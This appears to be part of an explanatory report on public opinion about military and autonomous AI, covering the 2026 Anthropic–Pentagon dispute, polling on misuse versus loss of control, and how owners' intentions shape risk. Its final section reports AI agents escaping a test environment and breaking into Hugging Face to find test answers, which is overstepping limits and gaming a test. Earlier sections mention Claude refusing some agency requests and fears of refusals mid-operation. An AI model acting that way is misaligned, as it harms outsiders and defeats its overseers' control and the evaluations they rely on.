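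They object morally to how the decision to kill is made, as well as to its results. A soldier who sees an enemy trying to surrender, or a boy carrying what might be a rifle, can hesitate and choose not to shoot. A machine matches a person to a target description without understanding that it is about to end a life. They believe that killing someone this way denies that person's dignity, even if the machine has identified the right person and a soldier would have fired too.

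Others object that nobody could fairly be held responsible when such a weapon kills the wrong person, because the commander may not have been able to foresee the mistake and a machine can't be guilty of anything. In a poll reported by Amnesty International (2019), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, 54% of people who opposed them said the weapons would be unaccountable, and 66% said that letting machines kill would cross a moral line.

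Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that civilians are no better off being killed by a human than by a machine. They point out that soldiers kill out of fear, anger and exhaustion, while a machine has none of these feelings and, because it doesn't need to protect itself, can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. They also argue that armies already hold commanders responsible for what their subordinates do, and could hold the people who program or deploy a weapon responsible for what it does. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) also argues that critics define autonomous weapons too broadly and misunderstand the legal rule against attacking civilians.

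The argument from military necessity is that an army without autonomous weapons may lose to one that has them. An autonomous drone can keep working when the enemy jams its radio link, react faster than a human pilot and attack without risking a soldier's life. On this view, a government that gives up such weapons for moral reasons may leave its soldiers and citizens less protected. Critics answer that when machines on both sides react within seconds, commanders may be unable to stop an accident from turning into a larger conflict.

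If better technology led autonomous weapons to kill far fewer civilians than soldiers do, people who oppose them only because of their errors would have reason to change their minds. People who object on grounds of dignity would not, because they think a machine should never decide to kill. The American experiment suggests that the public includes both groups, since many people switched to the autonomous drone when it was more accurate, but a sizeable minority did not.

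Even a perfectly accurate weapon could make war more likely. *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats* argues that autonomous weapons let countries use force with far fewer deaths among their soldiers, far less money and far less political risk for leaders. An invaded country could hold out longer and lose fewer troops, but a leader who wants to invade a neighbour would also have fewer soldiers' deaths to justify to the public.

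## Who should set the limits when a company and a government disagree?

In early 2026 the US military had a dispute with one of its AI suppliers over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Most surveys about military AI ask whether people find a use acceptable. Some of the polls after this dispute also asked who should be allowed to prohibit a use.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic is an American company that develops Claude, a general-purpose model. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited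 mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. He threatened otherwise to declare it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation.

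The Pentagon formally applied the label on 3 March under two procurement laws. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under one law and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case requires a hostile motive. The majority in Washington decided that the law in their case does not, and the dissenting judge disagreed.

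Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it. That day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities" (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*). Other parts of the government still work with the company. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met Anthropic and five other companies on 3 December and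 discussed a voluntary accord that all six had signed.

### The case for elected governments

Voters can replace a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but the public can't vote out a company's chief executive. If every supplier could forbid lawful uses of its product, military policy would depend partly on which products the armed forces happened to buy. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

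Limits set by a supplier can also be hard to apply. Axios's *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports a senior official's claim that both of Anthropic's categories had large grey areas and that the Pentagon could not negotiate each case with a company. For example, the two sides might disagree over whether a missile defence system that fires automatically is a fully autonomous weapon. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy.

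The government also feared that Claude might refuse an order in the middle of an operation. Once Claude is running on military systems, Anthropic can't see the military's requests, change the model or switch it off. The government dropped its claim that the company could tamper with the model after delivery, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the appeals court thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates. A commander could break a contract term in an emergency, but a refusal trained into Claude would take effect even if nobody at Anthropic knew about the operation. The evidence that this might happen was weak. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

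Even if elected officials should decide how an army fights, they don't necessarily have the right to punish a supplier that won't take part. Nobody in the California case disputed that the Pentagon could choose another vendor, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the designation but agrees that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He worries about the uncertainty created when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

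How much power a refusal gives a company therefore depends on its competitors. A refusal by the only capable supplier comes close to a veto, but if the military has several good alternatives, the company loses a sale and the military does what it planned. In February the official who spoke to Axios admitted that rival models were "just behind" Claude in specialised government work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models within weeks.

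### The case for a supplier's right to refuse

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. On lethal autonomous warfare, it told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Anthropic may know better than the Pentagon what Claude can do. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, called the limits "reasonable" and said that language models were not ready for fully autonomous weapons. He took this view even though he had led the military's Project Maven, which Google's staff protested against in 2018, as O'Brien and Toropin (2026) report in *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*.

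The company argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy records of people's movements from a data broker. A team of analysts could investigate only a few of those people, while an AI system could search for patterns in the lives of all of them. If the law does not account for that difference, a promise to use Claude only lawfully gives little protection.

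A much more accurate Claude would resolve the objection about reliability but strengthen the one about surveillance, because it would be better at surveilling people.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in either use. He said mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and the military did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the limits would hardly have restricted the Pentagon, but Anthropic would also have had less need of them. Anthropic replied that the Pentagon's last offer contained legal language that would have let the Pentagon ignore the safeguards whenever it liked. So the two sides described almost the same acceptable purposes but disagreed about whether the Pentagon's word was enough.

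Even people who approve of Anthropic's limits may doubt that companies should set them. A company can drop a limit when its owners or its market change, and its terms cover only its own products. On 27 February, Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal and claimed it contained the same protections. Amodei dismissed them as "safety theater" in an internal memo that a news site published. Many of OpenAI's customers were also unconvinced. The Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026) reports that the number of people uninstalling ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, rose by 295% overnight. Customers can pressure a company this way only if they hear about the contract, and many military contracts are never made public.

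### Leaving it to the legislature

*Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a poll about the dispute sponsored by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. Daniel Castro, a vice-president at ITIF, argues that the country can't settle military AI through standoffs between the Pentagon and one company at a time. If the military needs certain capabilities, he says, politicians should instead debate this openly and write the answer into law.

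A statute would apply to every supplier, and a defence secretary could not waive it. If Congress banned AI-powered mass surveillance of Americans, the Pentagon's preferred clause, "all lawful uses", would exclude it too, and that part of the dispute would end.

Congress would still have to define mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, so it would face the same unclear cases as the negotiators. Passing a law might take years, and outsiders would struggle to check whether secret programmes obeyed it. The law might also permit something that a supplier thinks wrong, which would again raise the question of whether the supplier has a right to refuse. But refusing a policy that elected representatives have openly approved is harder to justify than refusing a clause in a contract.

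The courts have not settled who should set the limits, because they were ruling on procurement law, free speech and fair procedure. But the appeals court's decision strengthens the executive if it stands. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) suggests that the government could use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions interfere with its operations.

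### Four polls and three questions

Pollsters ran four surveys between 25 February and 12 March 2026, and some of the sponsors had taken sides on the issues. Morning Consult ran ITIF's poll and another for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards and whose president had asked Congress to investigate the designation. *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026) presents the results of the second poll. Data for Progress ran the survey in *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) for Demand Progress, which campaigns against warrantless surveillance. Change Research named no outside sponsor for its survey, *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026).

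| Poll | Dates and sample | Question or choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | 25 February, 1,976 adults | Companies may restrict uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, or they must give the military full access | 53% restrict, 29% full access |
| Change Research | 8–12 March, 1,541 registered voters | The company decides regardless of what the military wants, the two work out a compromise, or the military may use any important US technology | 42% company, 23% compromise, 17% military |
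| Demand Progress | 6–8 March, 1,251 likely voters | Should the government be able to compel companies to give it unrestricted access? | 53% no for military operations, 66% no for analysing citizens' personal data |
| Rocco (Americans for Responsible Innovation) | 6–8 March, 2,200 adults | Should decisions to use lethal force involve meaningful human judgement, rather than being left entirely to AI? | 75% yes |

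ITIF and Change Research both asked about a company's right to set limits, and the wording made a large difference. In ITIF's poll, 67% said companies have a responsibility to set limits on their products even if the government wants to use them differently, but support fell to 53% when the alternative was full access for the military. In Change Research's poll, which offered a compromise, only 42% chose the company. Among people who chose either the company or the military, however, the company's share was higher in Change Research's poll (71%, from 42% against 17%) than in ITIF's (65%, from 53% against 29%).

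Whether the government should be able to force a company to comply is a separate question. A person may think Anthropic was wrong to refuse and still want the Pentagon to cancel the contract rather than compel the company. Demand Progress found that 53% opposed compulsion for military operations. ITIF also found 53% in favour of a company's right to set restrictions, but it was asking a different question. When ITIF asked about using emergency laws to force companies to comply, 45% were opposed and 35% in favour, but Republicans supported the idea by 54% to 29%.

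Limits on a specific use attract the broadest agreement, partly because respondents aren't asked who should impose them. In ITIF's poll, 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Among Republicans, 81% said so, but only 43% would let companies restrict their products. So at least 38% of Republicans (81 minus 43) wanted a human to decide but did not choose to let companies insist on it. For the same reason, the 75% in the poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation can't count as support for Anthropic. That poll's headline also says that three-quarters of Americans support limits on AI surveillance, but the 76% figure is for people who said they were concerned about surveillance.

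### Overreach or national security?

ITIF also asked whether penalising Anthropic was government overreach or necessary for national security, and it published two different results. Its memo reports that 50% of people who were aware of the dispute chose overreach and 35% chose national security. The memo's key figures also include a split of 47% to 29%, without saying which respondents it covers. ITIF's press release gives the 50% to 35% result as the view of "Americans", without saying that it covers only people who were aware of the dispute.

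The lower pair of figures probably covers all adults. In the survey, 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute. If the other 44% are the people ITIF counted as aware, then about 45% of everyone else must have sided with Anthropic and 24% with the government to produce the overall figures. On that assumption, people who had heard about the dispute were more likely to have an opinion, and support for the government differed more between the two groups (35% against 24%) than support for Anthropic (50% against 45%). Better-informed respondents may differ in other ways, such as age or politics, so the news coverage did not necessarily change anyone's mind. Respondents were also judging a threat, because the government had not yet imposed penalties by 25 February.

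Two weeks later Change Research described the dispute to voters and asked which side they agreed with. 47% chose Anthropic and 31% chose Hegseth. Democrats backed Anthropic by 78% to 4%, while Republicans backed Hegseth by 62% to 14%. The Republicans in ITIF's poll who knew of the dispute had been much more evenly split, with 44% calling the penalties necessary and 39% calling them overreach. Between the two polls, Trump had publicly called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". Change Research's question also named Hegseth, which may have led some people to answer as supporters or opponents of the administration.

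### The same power for different purposes

The Pentagon was the controller of its copies of Claude, and Anthropic, the developer, was trying to limit by contract what the Pentagon could use them for. The polls therefore show how people feel about a developer restricting a controller, and those feelings depend on the purpose. In Demand Progress's poll, opposition to government compulsion was 13 percentage points higher for analysing citizens' data than for military operations. The government and the power were the same in both cases, but the people exposed were different. Respondents could imagine the government searching their own records, whereas many probably pictured military operations abroad.

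Support for a company's right to set limits does not seem to come from trust in companies. When ITIF asked whom people trusted most with decisions about AI, 22% chose an independent scientific or ethics board, 14% chose the military and 14% chose AI companies. Many respondents may just have wanted someone to be able to say no to the government. None of the published results includes Congress as a choice, although many people who picked "something else" in Change Research's poll called for Congress to act.

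None of the polls measured how dangerous Claude seemed to people under either side's terms. They also cover only one country over 16 days and one dispute, in which a Republican administration wanted fewer limits than the company did. Democrats might be less protective of a company that defied a Democratic president.

To test how much of the support for Anthropic is support for companies' rights, a poll could reverse the roles for half the respondents. That half would read about a company that wants to sell the police a mass surveillance system and a government that forbids it. People who believe companies should decide how their technology is used would side with the company in both versions, while people who mainly object to surveillance would side with the government in the reversed one.

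## Do people fear AI acting on its own more than people misusing it?

In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on 30 September, 52% of American adults were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about harm from autonomous AI agents, which carry out tasks with little or no supervision. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that they were concerned about neither. The polls on Anthropic's dispute covered who should restrict AI, but did not compare these two fears.

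Many people who chose misuse were also worried about AI itself. In the same poll, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% had little or no concern. Since 52% chose misuse, at least 25% of respondents (73 + 52 − 100) must have been concerned about human survival and still found misuse more worrying. The survival question didn't specify how AI might threaten us, so some people may have been thinking of misuse, such as a terrorist using AI to design a virus.

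Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. The poll shows that more people chose misuse, but not how much more it worried them. Someone who finds misuse slightly more worrying counts the same as someone who thinks rogue AI is science fiction. The two options also overlap, since a criminal could release an autonomous agent. The question was also unclear about which humans were misusing AI, so some people may have pictured hackers and others AI companies, whose leaders 74% of respondents trusted little or not at all.

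Another September poll found the same order. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most of the 2,051 adults in its survey with YouGov worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use AI to harm others.

An October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, does not show whether people fear AI acting on its own more than people misusing it, because it did not ask them to compare the two. About eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, but about as many wanted the government to protect workers. Human control also would not prevent misuse such as a police officer sending a patrol robot to follow his former wife.

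### How risky, and how likely?

For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, researchers asked 1,100 people in Germany about 71 things AI might do within ten years. Each person rated 15 of them, chosen at random, on questions including how likely each was to happen and how much risk it posed to them personally. About 230 people rated each one.

Participants answered on six-point scales, which the researchers converted to run from −100% to +100%. The six possible answers on risk were worth −100%, −60%, −20%, +20%, +60% and +100%. A score of 68.4% is an average rating, not the percentage of people who saw a risk.

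In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) later compared these answers with those of 119 academic AI experts.

| In ten years, AI ... | Likelihood, public | Likelihood, experts | Risk, public | Risk, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 67.7 | 90.5 | 68.4 | 77.8 |
| supervises our private life | 55.6 | 61.1 | 67.1 | 64.7 |
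| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18.1 | −24.2 | 57.2 | 43.9 |
| destroys humanity | −19.8 | −76.0 | 42.3 | 30.7 |

The public gave criminal misuse the highest risk score of all 71 statements. AI that humans can no longer control came eighth, 11.2 points lower, or just over a quarter of one step on the six-point scale. The gap is not large, but it is probably real. If ratings of these two statements varied about as much as ratings in general, it is about twice its standard error.

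The gap in perceived likelihood was much larger, at almost 50 points. People were fairly sure that criminals would misuse AI and only leaned towards thinking that humans would lose control of it. Yet they rated the two outcomes almost equally risky, so they may have judged risk mainly by how bad each outcome would be. Across all 71 statements, ratings of likelihood and risk had no statistically clear link.

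But the destruction of humanity scored 42.3, well below AI that decides on hiring and firing (58.0). It should have come top if people had judged only how bad each outcome would be. Some people probably scored it low because they didn't believe it would happen, while others ignored its likelihood. We therefore can't tell from these scores whether people think losing control of AI would be less terrible than criminal misuse, or only less likely. Researchers could find out by asking people to assume that each had happened and rate the harm.

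### What AI researchers expect

The experts rated criminal misuse 34 points riskier than uncontrollable AI, a gap three times as large as the public's. They were almost certain that misuse would happen, but leaned towards thinking that humans would keep control of AI for the next ten years.

On average, the experts saw less risk than the public across all the statements (19.3 against 34.7). But they saw more risk than the public did in criminal misuse, in AI that supervises people's behaviour in public (61.5 against 45.8) and in AI that favours certain groups (62.3 against 38.2).

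Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so their average score for any one statement is imprecise. The difference between the experts' 43.9 and the public's 57.2 for the risk of uncontrollable AI could easily be due to chance. But the 42-point difference in how likely the two groups thought uncontrollable AI was is too large for chance to explain well.

Brauner and colleagues found the experts by emailing about 450 researchers and encouraging them to pass the invitation on. Of those who took part, 77 worked in Germany, and 11 claimed only basic knowledge of AI. A specialist in medical imaging may also have no particular insight into whether people could lose control of an AI system. Brauner and colleagues warn that experts are usually only slightly better than lay people at predicting complex technological change. Their paper dates from August 2025, so both groups answered before AI agents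 broke into real systems in summer 2026.

### Changing how freely a system acts

Losing control of AI and criminals misusing it differ in so many ways that we can learn little about the effect of autonomy by comparing them. In *Suspicious of AI?*, Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025) varied autonomy directly. They mainly studied why people believe conspiracy theories about AI, but they also measured how threatening people thought such technology was to society, which is closer to perceived risk.

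In their first experiment, 400 Americans read about ShopWise, an invented AI that recommends products in a shopping app. Half read that it needed instructions from users and half that it didn't. The researchers separately varied whether it served its users' interests or those of the app's developers. A second experiment did much the same with ChatBanker, an invented chatbot for a banking app. The third repeated the shopping experiment with 797 people in the United States and China.

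The table shows how much each change raised the average answers on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Needs no user input: threat | Needs no user input: conspiracy beliefs | Serves the company, not users: threat | Serves the company, not users: conspiracy beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, United States | +0.65 | +0.91 | +0.34 | +0.64 |
| Banking, United States | +0.21 | +0.54 | +0.55 | +0.50 |
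| Shopping, United States and China | +0.48 | +0.70 | +0.97 | +0.75 |

Greater autonomy increased conspiracy beliefs in all three experiments. It also made the shopping AI seem clearly more threatening, but its effect on the perceived threat from the banking chatbot was small enough to be due to chance. On average, people rated even the more autonomous systems below the middle of the threat scale.

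The size of an effect depends on how strongly the descriptions differ, so the last experiment doesn't show that people care twice as much about whose interests an AI serves as about its autonomy. In the banking experiment, for example, the two descriptions of the chatbot's autonomy changed how autonomous it seemed by only half a point, whereas the two descriptions of its interests changed how well they seemed to match the users' by almost three points.

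The shopping experiments also varied more than autonomy. Zhao and colleagues write that their descriptions of autonomy raised the possibility of the AI invading users' privacy. Some people may have felt threatened because the AI would watch them, and might have minded less if it had acted without instructions but collected no information about them.

Fear of misuse and fear of autonomous AI may also overlap. In an earlier survey of 300 Americans, the researchers asked about theories in which powerful people use AI to monitor everyone, and others in which AI plans to control humanity. People who believed one kind usually believed the other (a correlation of 0.78), and the researchers combined them into a single measure. A general suspicion of AI may explain both. If so, asking people to choose between the two fears, as Quinnipiac did, would make the people who chose each one look more different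 than they are.

People may also confuse a system that acts on its own with one that works for someone else. In the first shopping experiment, participants thought ShopWise was more autonomous when it served the developers (4.32 out of 7) than when it served users (3.51), although whom it served had nothing to do with whether it needed instructions. The effect did not recur in the later experiments, so it may depend on the exact wording. But a tenant who sees a patrol robot ignore her and keep following her neighbour could easily think it is out of control when it is doing what the police told it to do.

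### Autonomy, error or responsibility?

Someone may object to an autonomous patrol robot simply because no human approves its actions. Or they may expect it to make more mistakes, or fear that nobody will be held responsible for them.

Few people object to AI acting on its own in every task. CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* found that Americans tend to be comfortable with AI proofreading a text or searching online, but less comfortable with it doing their taxes or driving their taxi. A 2026 survey described in Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that people were more open to AI helping with some high-stakes decisions than to AI making them alone. Both results could reflect a fear of error, because a mistake in a tax return does more harm than a missed comma.

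The German ratings are harder to explain by error alone. AI that diagnoses illnesses had a risk score of 20.9, while AI that decides on treatment had 45.9, perhaps because a doctor can still correct a wrong diagnosis. But AI that takes off, flies and lands an aeroplane scored 37.0, close to the average for all 71 statements. AI that administers justice scored 64.6, even though a mistake in the air can kill hundreds of people and most people never stand trial. Respondents may think a judge needs human understanding and a pilot doesn't, or they may already trust autopilots because they know aircraft use them.

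When the same Germans chose the single most important goal for governing AI, 45.3% picked human control and supervision, 4.7% picked robustness and security, and 4.5% picked accountability. Many may want human supervision because a person can catch mistakes and take the blame for those that remain, so these figures may overstate how much more they cared about human involvement than about preventing errors or having someone to hold responsible.

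Concern about errors seems to be a large part of people's objection to autonomy. Precision mattered more than autonomy in Kreps and colleagues' conjoint experiment, and in a second experiment, better accuracy won many Americans over to autonomous drones. But some still preferred a human pilot, and promising accountability didn't raise support for the drones. Both experiments measured support or preference, not perceived danger.

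Zhao and colleagues didn't vary error or accountability. To separate the three objections, researchers could ask people how dangerous the patrol robot seems in eight versions, which differ in whether an officer approves each action, whether the robot follows the wrong person often or rarely, and whether a named commander must compensate anyone it wrongly follows.

If tenants object only to mistakes, removing the officer should make no difference as long as the error rate stays the same and they believe the stated rate. If they want someone to answer for the robot, naming a commander should shrink the gap between the approved and unapproved versions. Any remaining gap would be better evidence that they object to autonomy itself, although some tenants might still expect an officer to stop the worst mistakes.

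### Before and after the summer of 2026

The break-ins by AI agents in summer 2026 could have made people more afraid of AI acting on its own. The best evidence would be answers to the same question from before and after the break-ins. Quinnipiac gives no earlier result for its question asking people to choose between misuse and autonomous agents, so the share who chose agents, 33%, may have risen or fallen since spring.

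It did repeat a broader question about whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55% expected more harm (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that this was 11 points higher than in April 2025. In September, after the incidents, the figure was 53%. The large rise therefore came before the summer, and no similar rise followed.

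Worry had also been growing on other measures. *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a December 2025 Fox News poll, found that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points from two years before. Gallup found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, and from 36% to 47% among adults under 30. But the overall 2026 share was about the same as in 2023 (40%), and yearly polls are too infrequent to show the effect of one summer's news.

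Even Quinnipiac's repeated question is a weak test of whether the incidents mattered. A break-in at a technology company may not affect most people's daily lives, so someone could have become much more afraid of autonomous agents and still given the same answer in September as in March.

Comparing different polls is riskier still. In February, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In October, 64% told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast. However, 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC results gave an opinion. Among people with an opinion, the share who thought AI was moving too fast was 75% in Pew's poll and 65% in AP-NORC's. The change between the polls is therefore either close to zero or a fall of ten points, depending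 on whether unsure respondents are counted, and neither reading is reliable.

Opinion may also have changed within the parties without showing in the totals. In a poll that ended on 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought so. If the gap really widened, President Trump's opposition to slowing AI down may have influenced Republicans more than the incidents did. But the difference could also be due to the wording of the questions. When YouGov asked a similar question in early May, the figure was 71% among all Americans, which only Democrats reached in its poll three weeks later.

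Concern about human survival is not new either. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports a July 2023 poll in which about three in four Democrats and Republicans believed that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and 86% of voters thought it could accidentally cause a catastrophe. The poll measured belief that these things could happen rather than concern about them, so comparing it with Quinnipiac's 73% doesn't show a trend. But the earlier results do make it hard to attribute that 73% to the events of one summer.

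A survey could still measure how the next such incident affects public opinion. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports answers to the same core questions about AI from February and March 2026 and from June and July. A series like this could include separate questions about misuse and loss of control each time, without making people choose between them.

Researchers could also test the effect of the news directly. Half the participants would read that an AI agent had broken into a company on its own, and half that a criminal had used an agent to do it, with the same damage in both stories. If the first story raised only the fear of autonomous AI and the second only the fear of misuse, that would indicate that people distinguish between the two. If both stories raised both fears, the distinction would matter less to the public than the polls imply. Some readers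 of the first story might also blame the company that ran the agent, even though it did not intend the break-in.

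## Do the owner's intentions still matter once a system acts on its own?

A tenant who asks who runs the patrol robot in her hall is using the answer as a clue to how dangerous the robot is. It is a good clue if the robot does what its controller wants. If the robot might act against its controller's wishes, she could be in much the same danger under a kind controller as under a cruel one. (The owners discussed here are also the controllers, as AI companies are when they test their own models.)

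### What intentions can change

Misuse is the risk that depends most directly on the owner's intentions. An owner who wants to hurt demonstrators only has to order the system to do it. An owner with no such aim will try to keep employees from abusing the system and thieves from stealing it, but may fail.

The owner's intentions also affect accidents and loss of control, because the owner decides how much to spend on testing and monitoring. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. OpenAI then locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed training runs and built more isolated test environments, according to its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An owner who didn't care about outsiders would have had less reason to take these steps.

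But a malicious owner isn't necessarily a careless one. A dictator who plans to turn armed robots on a crowd has good reason to make sure they never turn on him, so he may spend heavily on control. A well-meaning company may be badly organised or in a hurry, even if its leaders would like to slow down. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has since estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate shows how fast a company can be moving while its chief executive worries about the speed. It doesn't show that Amodei ignored his own advice, because most of that year came before his appeal.

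The argument against judging a system by its owner is that good intentions only help if the system carries them out. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels of autonomy. A system at the lowest level pursues the objectives people set, while one at the highest can develop its own, so its owner's aims would be a poor guide to what it does next. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that risks to people grow as users hand over more control. They base this view on a review of research and product descriptions, not on accident counts, and they accept that some benefits grow too. Both papers argue against building fully autonomous systems at all, not just against letting bad owners have them.

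### A sum with two owners

Suppose a careful owner and a malicious owner each run the same system for a year. The chance of harm through misuse is 0.1% for the careful owner and 10% for the malicious one. Suppose also that every harm is equally bad, whatever its cause. The table adds the chance of loss of control under three assumptions.

| Chance of loss of control | Careful owner's total | Malicious owner's total | Ratio | Difference |
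|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% for both | 0.11% | 10.01% | 91 | 9.9 points |
| 5% for both | 5.1% | 15% | 2.9 | 9.9 points |
| 1% for the careful owner, 5% for the malicious one | 1.1% | 15% | 13.6 | 13.9 points |

When loss of control is very rare, a malicious owner is about 91 times as risky as a careful one, so asking who owns the system is an excellent way to judge its risk. When loss of control has a 5% chance under either owner, the ratio falls to about 3, because the careful owner's risk rises about 46-fold while the malicious owner's rises by half.

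Intentions still matter even though the ratio has fallen. Replacing the malicious owner with the careful one removes 9.9 percentage points of risk, as it did before, but the system is now dangerous whoever owns it.

If the careful owner can cut its chance of losing control to 1%, the ratio goes back up to about 14. This assumes somebody knows how to make the system more controllable and the careful owner has the resources to do it. If nobody knows how, the ratio stays at about 3 however much the owner cares. The careful owner should also put control first, since cutting the chance of losing control from 5% to 1% removes 4 percentage points of risk, while preventing all misuse would remove only 0.1.

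If both owners are equally likely to lose control of the system, the ratio of their risks can't exceed the ratio of their chances of misuse. With a 10% chance of misuse for the malicious owner and 0.1% for the careful one, that limit is 100. If thieves and dishonest employees raised the careful owner's chance of misuse to 1%, the malicious owner would be only about 10 times as risky, even if the chance of losing control were 0.01%.

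The least realistic assumption is that misuse and loss of control do equal damage. With loss of control at 5% for both owners, the ratio would fall from 2.9 to 1.2 if losing control did ten times as much damage as misuse, and rise to 17.5 if the reverse were true. So two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about how much the owner matters if they expect different amounts of damage from each harm. Adding the percentages gives the right expected damage but slightly overstates the chance that anything goes wrong, because both harms could happen in the same year. If the harms were independent, the chance of at least one under the malicious owner would be 14.5% rather than 15%.

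All these percentages are invented. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Different kinds of trust should reassure people about different risks. A tenant who trusts the police's motives has good reason to expect less misuse of their robot. She has reason to expect less loss of control only if she also thinks the police or the robot's supplier are competent enough to prevent it.

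### Legitimate tests that harmed outsiders

The 2026 break-ins happened while the owner was pursuing a legitimate aim. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, to decide what safeguards they needed before release. Agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. An internal research model drove most of the attack, though agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently related to such tests.

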